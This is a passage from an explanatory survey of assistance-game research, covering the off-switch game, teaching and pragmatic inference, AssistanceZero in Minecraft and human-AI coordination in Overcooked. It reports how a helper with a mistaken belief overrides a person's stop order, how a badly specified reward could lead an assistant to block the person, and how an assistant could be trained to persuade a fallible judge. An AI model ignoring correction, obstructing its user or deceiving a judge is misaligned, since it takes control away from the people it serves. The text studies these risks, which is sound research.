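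The model of her mistakes matters even more when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose the cup might contain medicine that she still needs, so that emptying it wrongly is worth −10 instead of −1. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, she almost never allows a mistake that large, and waiting is worth 0.44. If she instead makes the wrong decision 27% of the time however bad the result would be, perhaps because she isn't looking, waiting is worth −0.64, and the helper should leave the cup alone without offering her the choice. Noisy rationality therefore makes human oversight look most reliable where mistakes would do the most harm. This is reasonable if she would notice the mistake, but not if she doesn't understand the helper's plan.

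In a 2017 study of whether robots should obey orders, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when a person is imperfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders can do better than one that follows each order literally. Suppose the friend always prefers tea but asks for it only 73% of the time, so a helper that obeys each order makes the right drink 73% of the time. After nine mornings, a helper that makes whichever drink she has ordered more often has a 93% chance of making the right one.

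But the second helper relies on her preference staying the same. If she makes no mistakes and wants coffee one morning in four, the obedient helper is always right, while the second helper ends up right only three times in four. Milli and colleagues studied such errors, where a robot has the wrong model of what a person cares about or how rational she is. They suggested that robots should decide for themselves when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

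Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that the incentive to accept being switched off depends on the programmers having got the reward parameters right, and he constructed cases in which an error in them removes the incentive. A wrong starting belief can also remove it. Suppose a programming mistake makes the helper 99.9% sure that the friend has finished with the cup. The friend, who is wrong 5% of the time, tells it to stop. Her order multiplies the odds that she still needs the cup by 19, but that raises the probability only from 0.1% to 1.9%, so the helper concludes that she has made a mistake.

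One reply is to give the helper a broader set of possible reward functions and less confidence in any of them. This helps, but no set covers everything, and a completely unsure helper has to ask about everything. Carey argued for systems whose response to a shutdown command depends on less, such as one small component that programmers have verified. I think he is right, because people most need to be able to correct a badly informed helper, and the off-switch result explains only why a well-informed one would welcome correction.

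### People who are still learning, and groups of people

The game assumes that the human knows θ from the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), she has to learn it. She chooses among several options, like someone trying unfamiliar slot machines, and learns from experience what each is worth. The robot sees her choices and tries to choose better on her behalf. In simulations, a robot with the correct model of how she learned reduced regret for all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. A robot that assumed she already knew what she liked and only made random errors could do worse than no help, because it could prevent her from finding the better option.

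In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a human and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds of the same kind of game. The human sees something about the situation that the assistant can infer only from her actions. The paper measures success by "assistance regret", the reward lost compared with the best pair of policies the two could have used, and gives efficient algorithms with guarantees on this regret.

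With more than one person, the players no longer share a reward. Suppose two flatmates each set the heating for a day, and a controller then keeps it at the average of their two settings. One likes 20 degrees and the other 24. If each sets the temperature they like, the controller keeps the heating at 22. But if the first flatmate sets it to 16, the controller keeps it at 20, which is what she wants.

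Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, use a theorem about voting by Allan Gibbard to show that this problem is hard to avoid. When people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the robot does afterwards, almost any rule for combining their behaviour sometimes rewards them for misleading the robot. Among rules that don't involve chance, the only exceptions are those that allow just two outcomes and those that let one person decide. Fickinger and colleagues also found a case, in a small grid world, where one person could do better by misleading a robot that applied maximum-entropy IRL to two people's pooled behaviour.

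To mislead the robot, though, the flatmate has to spend a day at 16 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues suggest using this discomfort by having people control the system themselves for a while, so that they experience the results of their choices. This reduces the incentive to mislead, but the incentive grows again when the controller will run for years based on a few days of behaviour.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

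For years, researchers studied assistance games only in tiny worlds, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a much larger world, a simplified version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint, θ, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Placing or breaking a block scores +1 if the building gets closer to the blueprint and −1 if it gets further away.

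The assistant can help with some tasks while knowing little about the blueprint. For example, if the person has marked out the edge of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle. Other tasks, such as adding the final decorations, require a good idea of exactly what she wants.

The researchers fixed a model of the human builder and looked for the assistant's best response, which makes the problem a POMDP. They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and makes those that led to high reward more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house when given the blueprint, but when trained as an assistant without the blueprint, it learned to do almost nothing.

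Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because the reward is too noisy. The assistant's score depends on the human's actions as well as its own, and a sensible guess about where a block belongs will sometimes lose a point. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop placing them. Once it stops, it can't find out when placing blocks would help.

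Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and training it directly to place the right ones raised its share of the building to 7%. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will score, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both. The network reads everything that has happened so far and has four outputs, or heads:

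| Head | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which assistant actions are promising |
| Value | How much reward is still to come |
| Reward parameters | The probability of each type of block at each place in the blueprint |
| Human action | What the person will do next |

To choose an action, the program simulates many possible continuations. In each one, it picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws a human action from its predictions, and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprints. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the value head to estimate the remaining reward, then updates its estimates for all the actions that led there.

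The score depends on each block separately, so the program can calculate the average reward from the probability of each type of block at each place, without listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. This works in the game but not for tasks like cooking a meal or writing an essay, where the value of the result isn't a sum of points for separate parts.

With the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the policy head, so its advantage over PPO came from the training rather than from extra computation during the game. A version of the network that couldn't remember earlier events gave no help.

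### Choosing a model of the builder

The best response to a simulated person may be a poor response to a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior. They recorded 18 games by five people, who played half the games alone and half with an experienced player as assistant. They then measured how well each model predicted the recorded actions, using cross-entropy (the average log loss, where lower is better).

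| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, approximately noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, close to perfect planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 is equivalent to giving every recorded action a probability of 15%, and 12.23 is equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Giving each of the game's 20,000 or so actions equal probability would have scored 9.9, so the noisily rational model, at 12.23, did worse than guessing at random. It also built much too fast, finishing 79% of the house in three minutes, compared with only 25% for people.

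This is strong evidence against that model but weaker evidence against noisy rationality in general. A noisier model would have built more slowly and given more probability to unexpected actions. But people also have their own ways of moving around and ordering the work. Many orders lead to the same reward, and adding noise to the best plan can't predict which one a person will follow.

The behaviour-cloning model predicted individual actions best but built poorly. It had learned from only 18 games, and its small errors accumulated until it reached situations no person had been in. piKL, a method Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects this by adding planning. It runs the same kind of search as AlphaZero but starts from the cloned policy, so it favours actions that earn reward and that a person might take. One setting controls the balance between the two. With more weight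 on reward, the model built faster than people but predicted their actions less well. With more weight on the cloned policy, it predicted them slightly better but built too slowly.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. The researchers chose a piKL model for the main experiments, although behaviour cloning had lower cross-entropy. Predicting single actions accurately was evidently not enough to make a good training partner, since the assistant also needs a partner who eventually finishes the house.

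### How well the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble ordinary language-model products. One had learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. With the piKL builder, the results were:

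| Assistant | Human block actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

They also tested the assistants with 16 real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the human expert an average of 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitation assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

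The participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. This behaviour follows from treating her action as evidence about the blueprint, and nobody had programmed it.

Sixteen people are enough to show a difference this large. But the comparison with imitation was uneven, because the imitation assistant learned from only nine games of human assistance, while AssistanceZero could practise in a simulator that had the blueprint and scored every block. I take the results as good evidence that assistance games can work on a large scale when a simulator can score the outcome, but not as evidence that imitation would fail with much more data. The researchers also didn't test a full version of RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single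 moves in the game.

They suggest training language models in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions, a written description of a task would be θ, a second language model would play the user, and a third would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because it would have several turns to use the answers. They argue that it would also have less reason to deceive the user, since the judge would have the real task description and deceiving the user wouldn't be enough to pass.

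This depends on how reliable the judge is. In Minecraft, the score came from comparing blocks with a blueprint, so an assistant couldn't raise it through persuasion. A language model that judges an essay or a business plan can make mistakes, and training would then reward whatever persuades it. The simulated user would also need to behave like real users, including when they are confused or change their minds. Otherwise, the assistant would learn to expect behavior that differs from that of real users.

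## People who teach, and assistants that expect it

Someone making coffee alone should do it the quickest way. If a new helper who will make the coffee tomorrow is watching, she might also open the cupboard to show where the spare packets are, even though she doesn't need one today. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that doing a task efficiently can be an inefficient way to teach it. Ordinary IRL doesn't account for such teaching, because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. The researchers proved that in some assistance games, where only the human knows the shared reward, a person whose assistant relies on this assumption can do better by violating it.

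### One paperclip and one staple

Their example is a game in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At the start, it treats every value of θ as equally likely.

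Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that expects two staples from everyone with θ below 0.5 estimates her θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, so she gives up 0.02. The robot expects one of each only from someone who values the two equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

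The same comparison shows how far from 0.5 her θ can be before this stops paying. Two staples lead to 92 staples in total, and one of each leads to a total value of 1 + 50 = 51. The two are equally good when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot has no reason to respond differently once it knows she acts this way. When it sees one of each, its average estimate of θ is still 0.5, and 90 of a single item would be worth only 45. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other.

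The average benefit is small here. She changes her behaviour for only 11% of the possible values of θ, and the pair's average gain over all values is 0.27 on a total of 69.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teaching on a larger scale. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game. The robot inferred her rewards by maximum-entropy IRL, then started from a random square and acted alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching program chose its path by maximising

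reward along the path − η · (distance between the path's feature counts and the counts the robot would expect from the true rewards)²

where η sets the weight on teaching. In the example they show, this path visited both of the rewarding areas.

In tests on 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures: regret, error in the inferred rewards, and error in the behaviour those rewards predict. In a follow-up, regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many reward functions predict the same path, and the teacher cannot show which one is right. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, an advantage that people lack.

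### Literal and pragmatic assistants

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, separate two kinds of human from two kinds of assistant:

- A literal human pursues her goal without considering what the assistant will infer.
- A literal assistant assumes that the human is literal, as ordinary IRL does.
- A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they will teach a literal assistant.
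- A pragmatic assistant assumes that the human is pedagogic. (Milli and Dragan call it a pedagogic robot.)

People interpret speech pragmatically all the time. If someone says she ate some of the biscuits, her listener infers that she didn't eat all of them, because she would have said so if she had.

Suppose tea takes a mug and a teapot, while coffee takes only a mug. A literal friend who wants tea is equally likely to fetch either item first. The helper starts by treating the two drinks as equally likely. As before, the right drink is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and both together 8. If she fetches the teapot, any helper makes tea. If she fetches the mug, a literal helper assigns coffee a probability of two thirds, so it makes both drinks.

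A pedagogic friend who wants tea always fetches the teapot first, which costs her nothing. A pragmatic helper expects this, so when it sees the mug, it makes only coffee. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal friend | Pedagogic friend |
|---|---|---|
| Literal helper | 8.5 | 9 |
| Pragmatic helper | 7.5 | 10 |

The pragmatic helper produces both the best and the worst results. The worst occurs because a literal friend who wants tea sometimes picks up the mug first, and then gets coffee.

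### When each side allows for the other

The reasoning could continue, with a friend who allows for a pragmatic helper, a helper who allows for that, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) avoids this regress by looking for a pair of policies that already allow for each other. The human is noisily rational, but the value Q of each of her actions includes its effect on the robot's beliefs about θ. The robot uses this model to interpret her actions, so Q and the robot's interpretation depend on each other. The program must therefore solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the game. The human gets no separate reward for teaching, but she teaches when a better-informed robot would help her more. The model also assumes that she can work out what the robot currently believes.

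In one cooking game, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions fails to make the soup.

With four recipes, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| Human's rationality | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
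|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The comparison changes both the human and the robot, so it doesn't show what happens when only one of them adapts. Malik and colleagues tested part of this with robots that expected teaching, also in a cooking game with four recipes. Pairs made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught, even if she made random errors. When she acted as if alone, the pairs succeeded about 70% of the time if she was perfectly rational and about 40% if she wasn't.

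### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan proved that the four payoffs in the kitchen example fall in the same order in every game with a shared payoff, although some may be equal. The proof takes three steps:

1. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with her as a literal assistant does (10 and 9).
2. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal human would (9 and 8.5).
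3. The literal assistant is the best response to a literal human, so it does at least as well with her as a pragmatic assistant does (8.5 and 7.5).

Milli and Dragan conclude that it is worse for an assistant to assume a person is teaching when she isn't than to miss that she is teaching. This doesn't require the person to be rational, only that her attempts to teach don't make things worse.

The first mistake ranks as leaving the pair with less reward, partly because a pedagogic human is easier to help, whatever the assistant assumes. A fairer measure of each mistake is how much more reward the pair would have gained with the right assistant for the same person. By that measure, each mistake reduces the reward by 1 in the kitchen example, and the pragmatic helper does better on average if more than half of its users teach. The theorem does establish that the literal assistant has the better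 worst case, which is a good reason to prefer it when a designer knows nothing about the users.

Experiments with real people provide a stronger argument for the literal assistant. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) modelled a teacher who prefers the demonstrations most likely to lead an observer to the right reward function. In two experiments, people asked to teach behaved roughly as the model predicts. Milli and Dragan reused the data from the second experiment, in which 60 people moved around a grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants were paid only for their own points. The others were also paid for the points a learner scored in a new grid after watching them, and they more often visited several safe colours and walked in loops over safe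 tiles.

Milli and Dragan then measured how often each kind of assistant guessed the right reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant paired with people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than the literal assistant paired with people who were. But the pragmatic assistant did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

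One explanation is that some of the people asked to teach didn't teach in the way the pedagogic model describes. That model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changed. But the pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

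A model that blended literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's actions far better than a model of either alone, but giving it to the pragmatic assistant didn't improve the assistant's guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small numerical example that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about what caused it. This happens in their example only because the prior is wrong. One of the two possible causes is twice as common as the other in the data, but the program treats them as equally likely. The less accurate model happens to compensate for this error, and with the correct prior the more accurate model would do just as well.

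People may also teach robots without being told to. Malik and colleagues report encouraging signs of this from a pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary.

### Agreeing on what an action means

A person and a robot that want to cooperate still need to agree on a code. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for a blue object is the obvious code, but pressing blue for a red one works equally well if both expect it. Their method does not determine which code the two will settle on.

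Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac propose starting from what a literal human would do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026, they study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks already form a column. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places one block, then the robot places the other. A correct placement scores 1 and a wrong one −1.

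Let b be the robot's initial probability for the low shape. A literal person who wants the low shape always places her block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape does so half the time. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, its probability for the low shape therefore rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below one third, the result is below one half, however rational the robot thinks she is, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and still completes the tall shape, so she has no way to get the low one.

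A pedagogic person allows for the possibility that the robot might slip. If she wants the tall shape, placing her block on top makes a slip less likely, so she has a slight reason to start there. If she places it at the side instead, a pragmatic robot can infer that she wants the low shape and act at once.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signals and signalling carries no penalty. The computing time grows in proportion to the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The result doesn't cover the paperclip game, where signalling carried a penalty of 0.02. The proof also assumes that both players know the robot's starting belief, and it holds in the limit where both are perfectly rational.

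Because of that limit, a person can do little to correct the robot when its starting belief is furthest from the truth. Suppose a person with a β of 5 expects a literal robot with a β of 1. If b is 0.3, a block at the side raises the probability of the low shape to 93%, compared with at most 46% for a literal robot. If b is 0.01, someone who wants the tall shape gains less than 0.02 by starting on top, so she does it only 52% of the time. A block at the side then leaves the probability of the low shape at about 2%.

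Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that pragmatic robots give people more control over the outcome, no matter how accurate the robot's model is. This is true of people who know the code. Suppose b is 0.2. A literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time with anyone. A perfectly pragmatic robot is right every time with people who use the code, but only 60% of the time with literal people, because those who want the tall shape often place a block at the side without intending it as a signal.

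The players could also learn a code through practice. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed how this could work in the repeated game described earlier, where both players see the reward after each of T rounds. The best pair of policies is hard to find because there are so many pairs, about 763 billion with a dozen possible preferences and five actions for each player.

Their method avoids checking every pair. For any rule the assistant might follow, it is easy to work out the human's best action for each preference, so the search only has to cover the assistant's rules. Each further response in such a rule adds less than it would have added to a shorter one, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with these diminishing returns. The human's algorithm changes its plan rarely, and the assistant's adapts quickly when it does. Together they guarantee

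total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (total for the best fixed pair) − a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4)

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63%. Since the shortfall grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human signal, through sequences of actions, which policy the assistant should use, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor above 1 − 1/e unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

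These are worst-case guarantees, so the players may do much better in practice. But if each player has five actions, the first guarantee gives no useful bound before roughly two and a half million rounds, even if we ignore a logarithm and set the unstated constant to 1. It also requires the human to run her half of the algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round, and most of the assistants described so far cannot see the reward. Her preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to what happened in earlier rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover a friend who wants coffee today because the helper made tea yesterday.

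### Getting answers from someone who isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them expect more teaching. An assistant can also arrange things so that ordinary behaviour shows what a person wants. In the kitchen, reaching for the mug is ambiguous because both drinks need it. If the helper sets out the mug first, a friend who wants tea goes to the teapot and one who wants coffee goes to the coffee machine. The helper can then make the right drink without knowing whether the friend is trying to teach.

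In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study an assistant that commits to a policy at the start of each episode and tells the human what it is. The human then chooses her best response. The assistant's policy is part of her environment, so by changing it the assistant can watch her in many environments and rule out reward functions that fit her behaviour in only some of them.

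Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the assistant can create any transition rule and the human responds perfectly, some assistant policy will draw a response that reveals her reward function up to its scale and a constant. The right policy depends on the reward function the assistant is trying to find, so the result is mainly useful for verifying, in a single episode, whether a proposed reward function is correct. They acknowledge that the assumption about transition rules is very strong, since a real helper can make only limited changes to the environment, such as moving a kettle.

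Their practical algorithm needs less control. In each episode, it picks a reward function that fits all her responses so far, commits to the best policy for it, and uses her new response to rule out more candidates. Its average regret falls to zero under three conditions. She must respond perfectly, she must choose at random between equally good responses, and whenever a wrong reward function leads the assistant to a plan that is bad for her, at least one of her best responses must be inconsistent with that reward function.

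They tested the approach in a 7-by-7 maze where a simulated human moves a cart towards three rewards whose locations only she knows. The assistant unlocks two doors at each step, so its policy determines the maze. After a few episodes, it had much lower regret than a program that had seen her response to only one maze. It kept a clear advantage when she was noisily rational with a β of 10, which the assistant didn't know, and when it saw only the path she took. More observations in the same maze also helped, but much less than observations in new ones.

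The simulated human always knew the layout before moving. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave for future work the case where a person must infer the assistant's policy by watching it act.

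## What goes wrong when an assistant expects an optimal partner

An assistant can know exactly what a person wants and still get in her way. Suppose the friend and the helper have agreed on tea, and the milk is in the fridge. If each expects the other to fetch it, neither does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of failure separately from preference inference by giving both players the same known goal, so the assistant could be wrong only about how the person would act.

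At the time, programs trained largely by self-play, against copies of themselves, had done very well against human experts at Go, StarCraft and other games. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the absence of people in self-play did little harm because these games were competitive, but that self-play would work badly when a program had to cooperate with a person.

### Why a mistake helps an opponent and hurts a partner

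They explain the difference with two small game trees. An AI goes left or right, and then a person goes left or right. One set of payoffs is enough to follow the argument:

| | The person then goes left | The person then goes right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI goes left | 1 | 8 |
| The AI goes right | 3 | 7 |

In the competitive game, the person wants the AI's payoff to be as low as possible. She would go left in either case, so the AI goes right and expects 3. If she goes right by mistake, it gets 7. The AI gets at least 3 whatever she does, so it is safe even with a poor model of her.

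In the cooperative game, both players receive the payoff. The AI goes left because it expects her to go right, which would give them 8. If she goes left instead, they get 1, the worst result in the table. The AI could have guaranteed them at least 3 by going right.

The better choice depends on how often she makes mistakes. If she picks the worse option with probability p, going left is worth 8 − 7p on average and going right is worth 7 − 4p, so the AI should go right if p is more than a third. An AI that models her as noisily rational with β = 1 would still go left, because it expects her to make the mistake that loses 7 only about once in 1,100 games. That is sensible if her mistakes are random slips, but if she always goes left out of habit, they will get 1 every time.

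Cooperative self-play also exposes a program to less variety than competitive self-play does. In a competitive game, each copy gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so the program keeps meeting new strategies. In a cooperative game, once the two copies have found an arrangement that works, neither has a reason to change its play alone (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*). The arrangement may make no sense to anyone else. Carroll and colleagues describe an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. Two AI players learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would not immediately understand.

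Some programs trained this way had done well on teams with people in the video game Dota and a version of capture the flag. Carroll and colleagues point out that this success may have come from the programs' great individual skill rather than good coordination.

### The Overcooked kitchen

To test cooperation directly, they built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. It has since become a standard test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers use it to study coordination with new partners.

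The kitchen is laid out on a grid. The two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to the serving area. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
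|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | It is quicker to pass onions over the counter than to carry them round, which is not obvious |

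In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the person can fill pots more quickly and the AI can deliver soup more quickly. In one situation, the person is close to a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the AI is facing a pot that still needs an onion. The best plan is for her to turn round and fetch an onion while the AI serves the soup. But someone watching could guess that she is about to pick up a dish and serve the soup herself. An AI that expects her to play optimally will go for a dish too, and nobody will fill the other pot.

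### Training with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people online and recorded them playing together. They discarded incomplete games and games with scores below roughly what one player could earn alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They divided the games at random into two groups and trained a behaviour-cloning network on each. One clone served as a training partner for the AI, and the other, called the human proxy, took the place of a real person in the tests.

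In the first three kitchens in the table, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they did much worse. Sometimes two clones kept walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

The main comparison was between three agents, all trained with PPO, the trial-and-error algorithm described earlier:

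- The self-play agent trained with copies of itself.
- The population agent trained in a group of three, in which altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. Carroll and colleagues thought the variety might prepare it better for new partners.
- The human-aware agent trained with the clone. In four of the five kitchens it began with self-play and switched gradually to the clone, because agents that met a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

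The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves. With the human proxy, they struggled to match even the training clone playing as the assistant. The human-aware agent did better than both.

A weak partner lowers any agent's score, so a drop in score doesn't by itself show that the AI has coordinated badly. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy itself to see how high a well-matched agent could score. The self-play and population agents scored far below that agent, so the proxy's mistakes explain only part of the drop. The human-aware agent came closer.

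### A planner with almost the right model

The researchers also tried planners, which calculate their moves instead of learning them by trial and error. The calculations were feasible in only two of the kitchens. One planner, which had no model of the person, worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, made its own first move, saw what its partner had done, and planned again. It scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than the learned agents did when paired with copies of themselves. Its score fell sharply with the human proxy, largely because it expected its partner to move without delay and the proxy was much slower, like the people it imitated.

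A planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act did better. But when Carroll and colleagues gave the planner the training clone as its model of the proxy, the planner got stuck and could do worse than the one with no human model. The training clone and the proxy were both made from recordings of the same kind of people in the same kitchen, so the clone was probably closer to the proxy than any model would be to a real person.

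The planner got stuck because the researchers had removed all randomness to keep the calculation manageable. Both the planner and the clones always took the action they rated highest. Suppose the planner waits at a corner because its model predicts that the other cook will move on, but she waits too. Nothing has changed, so it makes the same prediction at the next step and waits again. These loops often lasted for the rest of the game.

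The human-aware agent had trained with a clone made from the same recordings and still did well with the proxy, probably because its training partner acted somewhat randomly, so the agent also encountered situations that less likely actions led to. This suggests that the planner failed mainly because it treated an approximate prediction as certain. A noisily rational model gives every action some probability, so it would have accounted for the possibility that the other cook would stay where she was. The planner could also have lowered its confidence each time she did something unexpected, as the drone described earlier did with a walking person.

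### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then tested the three learned agents with 60 people recruited online. Each person played in all five kitchens, but with only one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases, a person paired with the human-aware agent also did significantly better than two people playing together.

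The agents' results differed statistically significantly overall (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). F compares the variation between types of agent with the variation among games played with the same type. In pairwise comparisons, the human-aware agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

The result is somewhat less certain than these figures make it look. Judging by the 224, the analysis treated games as separate observations, although each person played several. If the groups were equal, only 20 people met each type of agent, so a few unusually good players in one group could have noticeably affected the result.

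The researchers also left out 41 of at most 300 games. In some of these, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people seemed to be testing the AI instead of cooking, for example by getting in its way. With these games included, the human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent was no longer quite significant (p = .06). The paper reports the overall result for the full data as F(2,250) = 4.10 with p < .01, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .018. Leaving out uncooperative players is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but an assistant in ordinary use would meet them too.

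The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. The researchers' explanation is that people, unlike the proxy, learn how to work with a difficult partner. The two tests also did not use exactly the same agents, because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and repeated only the simulations.

### Waiting, colliding and giving way

They describe several failures that suggest how this happened, though they present their interpretation as speculation.

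In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, but people use both. The agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while she was busy filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected movement in one direction around the ring for each part of the task. People had no such preference. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until they gave way. The human-aware agent sometimes did the same. When carrying a dish to a finished soup, it took the shorter path even if someone was in the way, but when carrying onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

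In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always went right and then down to carry a finished soup to the serving area, even when a person stood in the top right corner and going down first would have avoided her. People noticed this and kept out of the corner.

The collisions in the ring can happen even if the person is perfectly rational. If both directions are equally good, a rational stranger is as likely to choose one as the other. The agent wrongly expects her to follow a convention it developed with copies of itself. If it assumed noisy rationality, it would at least give both directions the same probability, but it would still have to watch which way she went.

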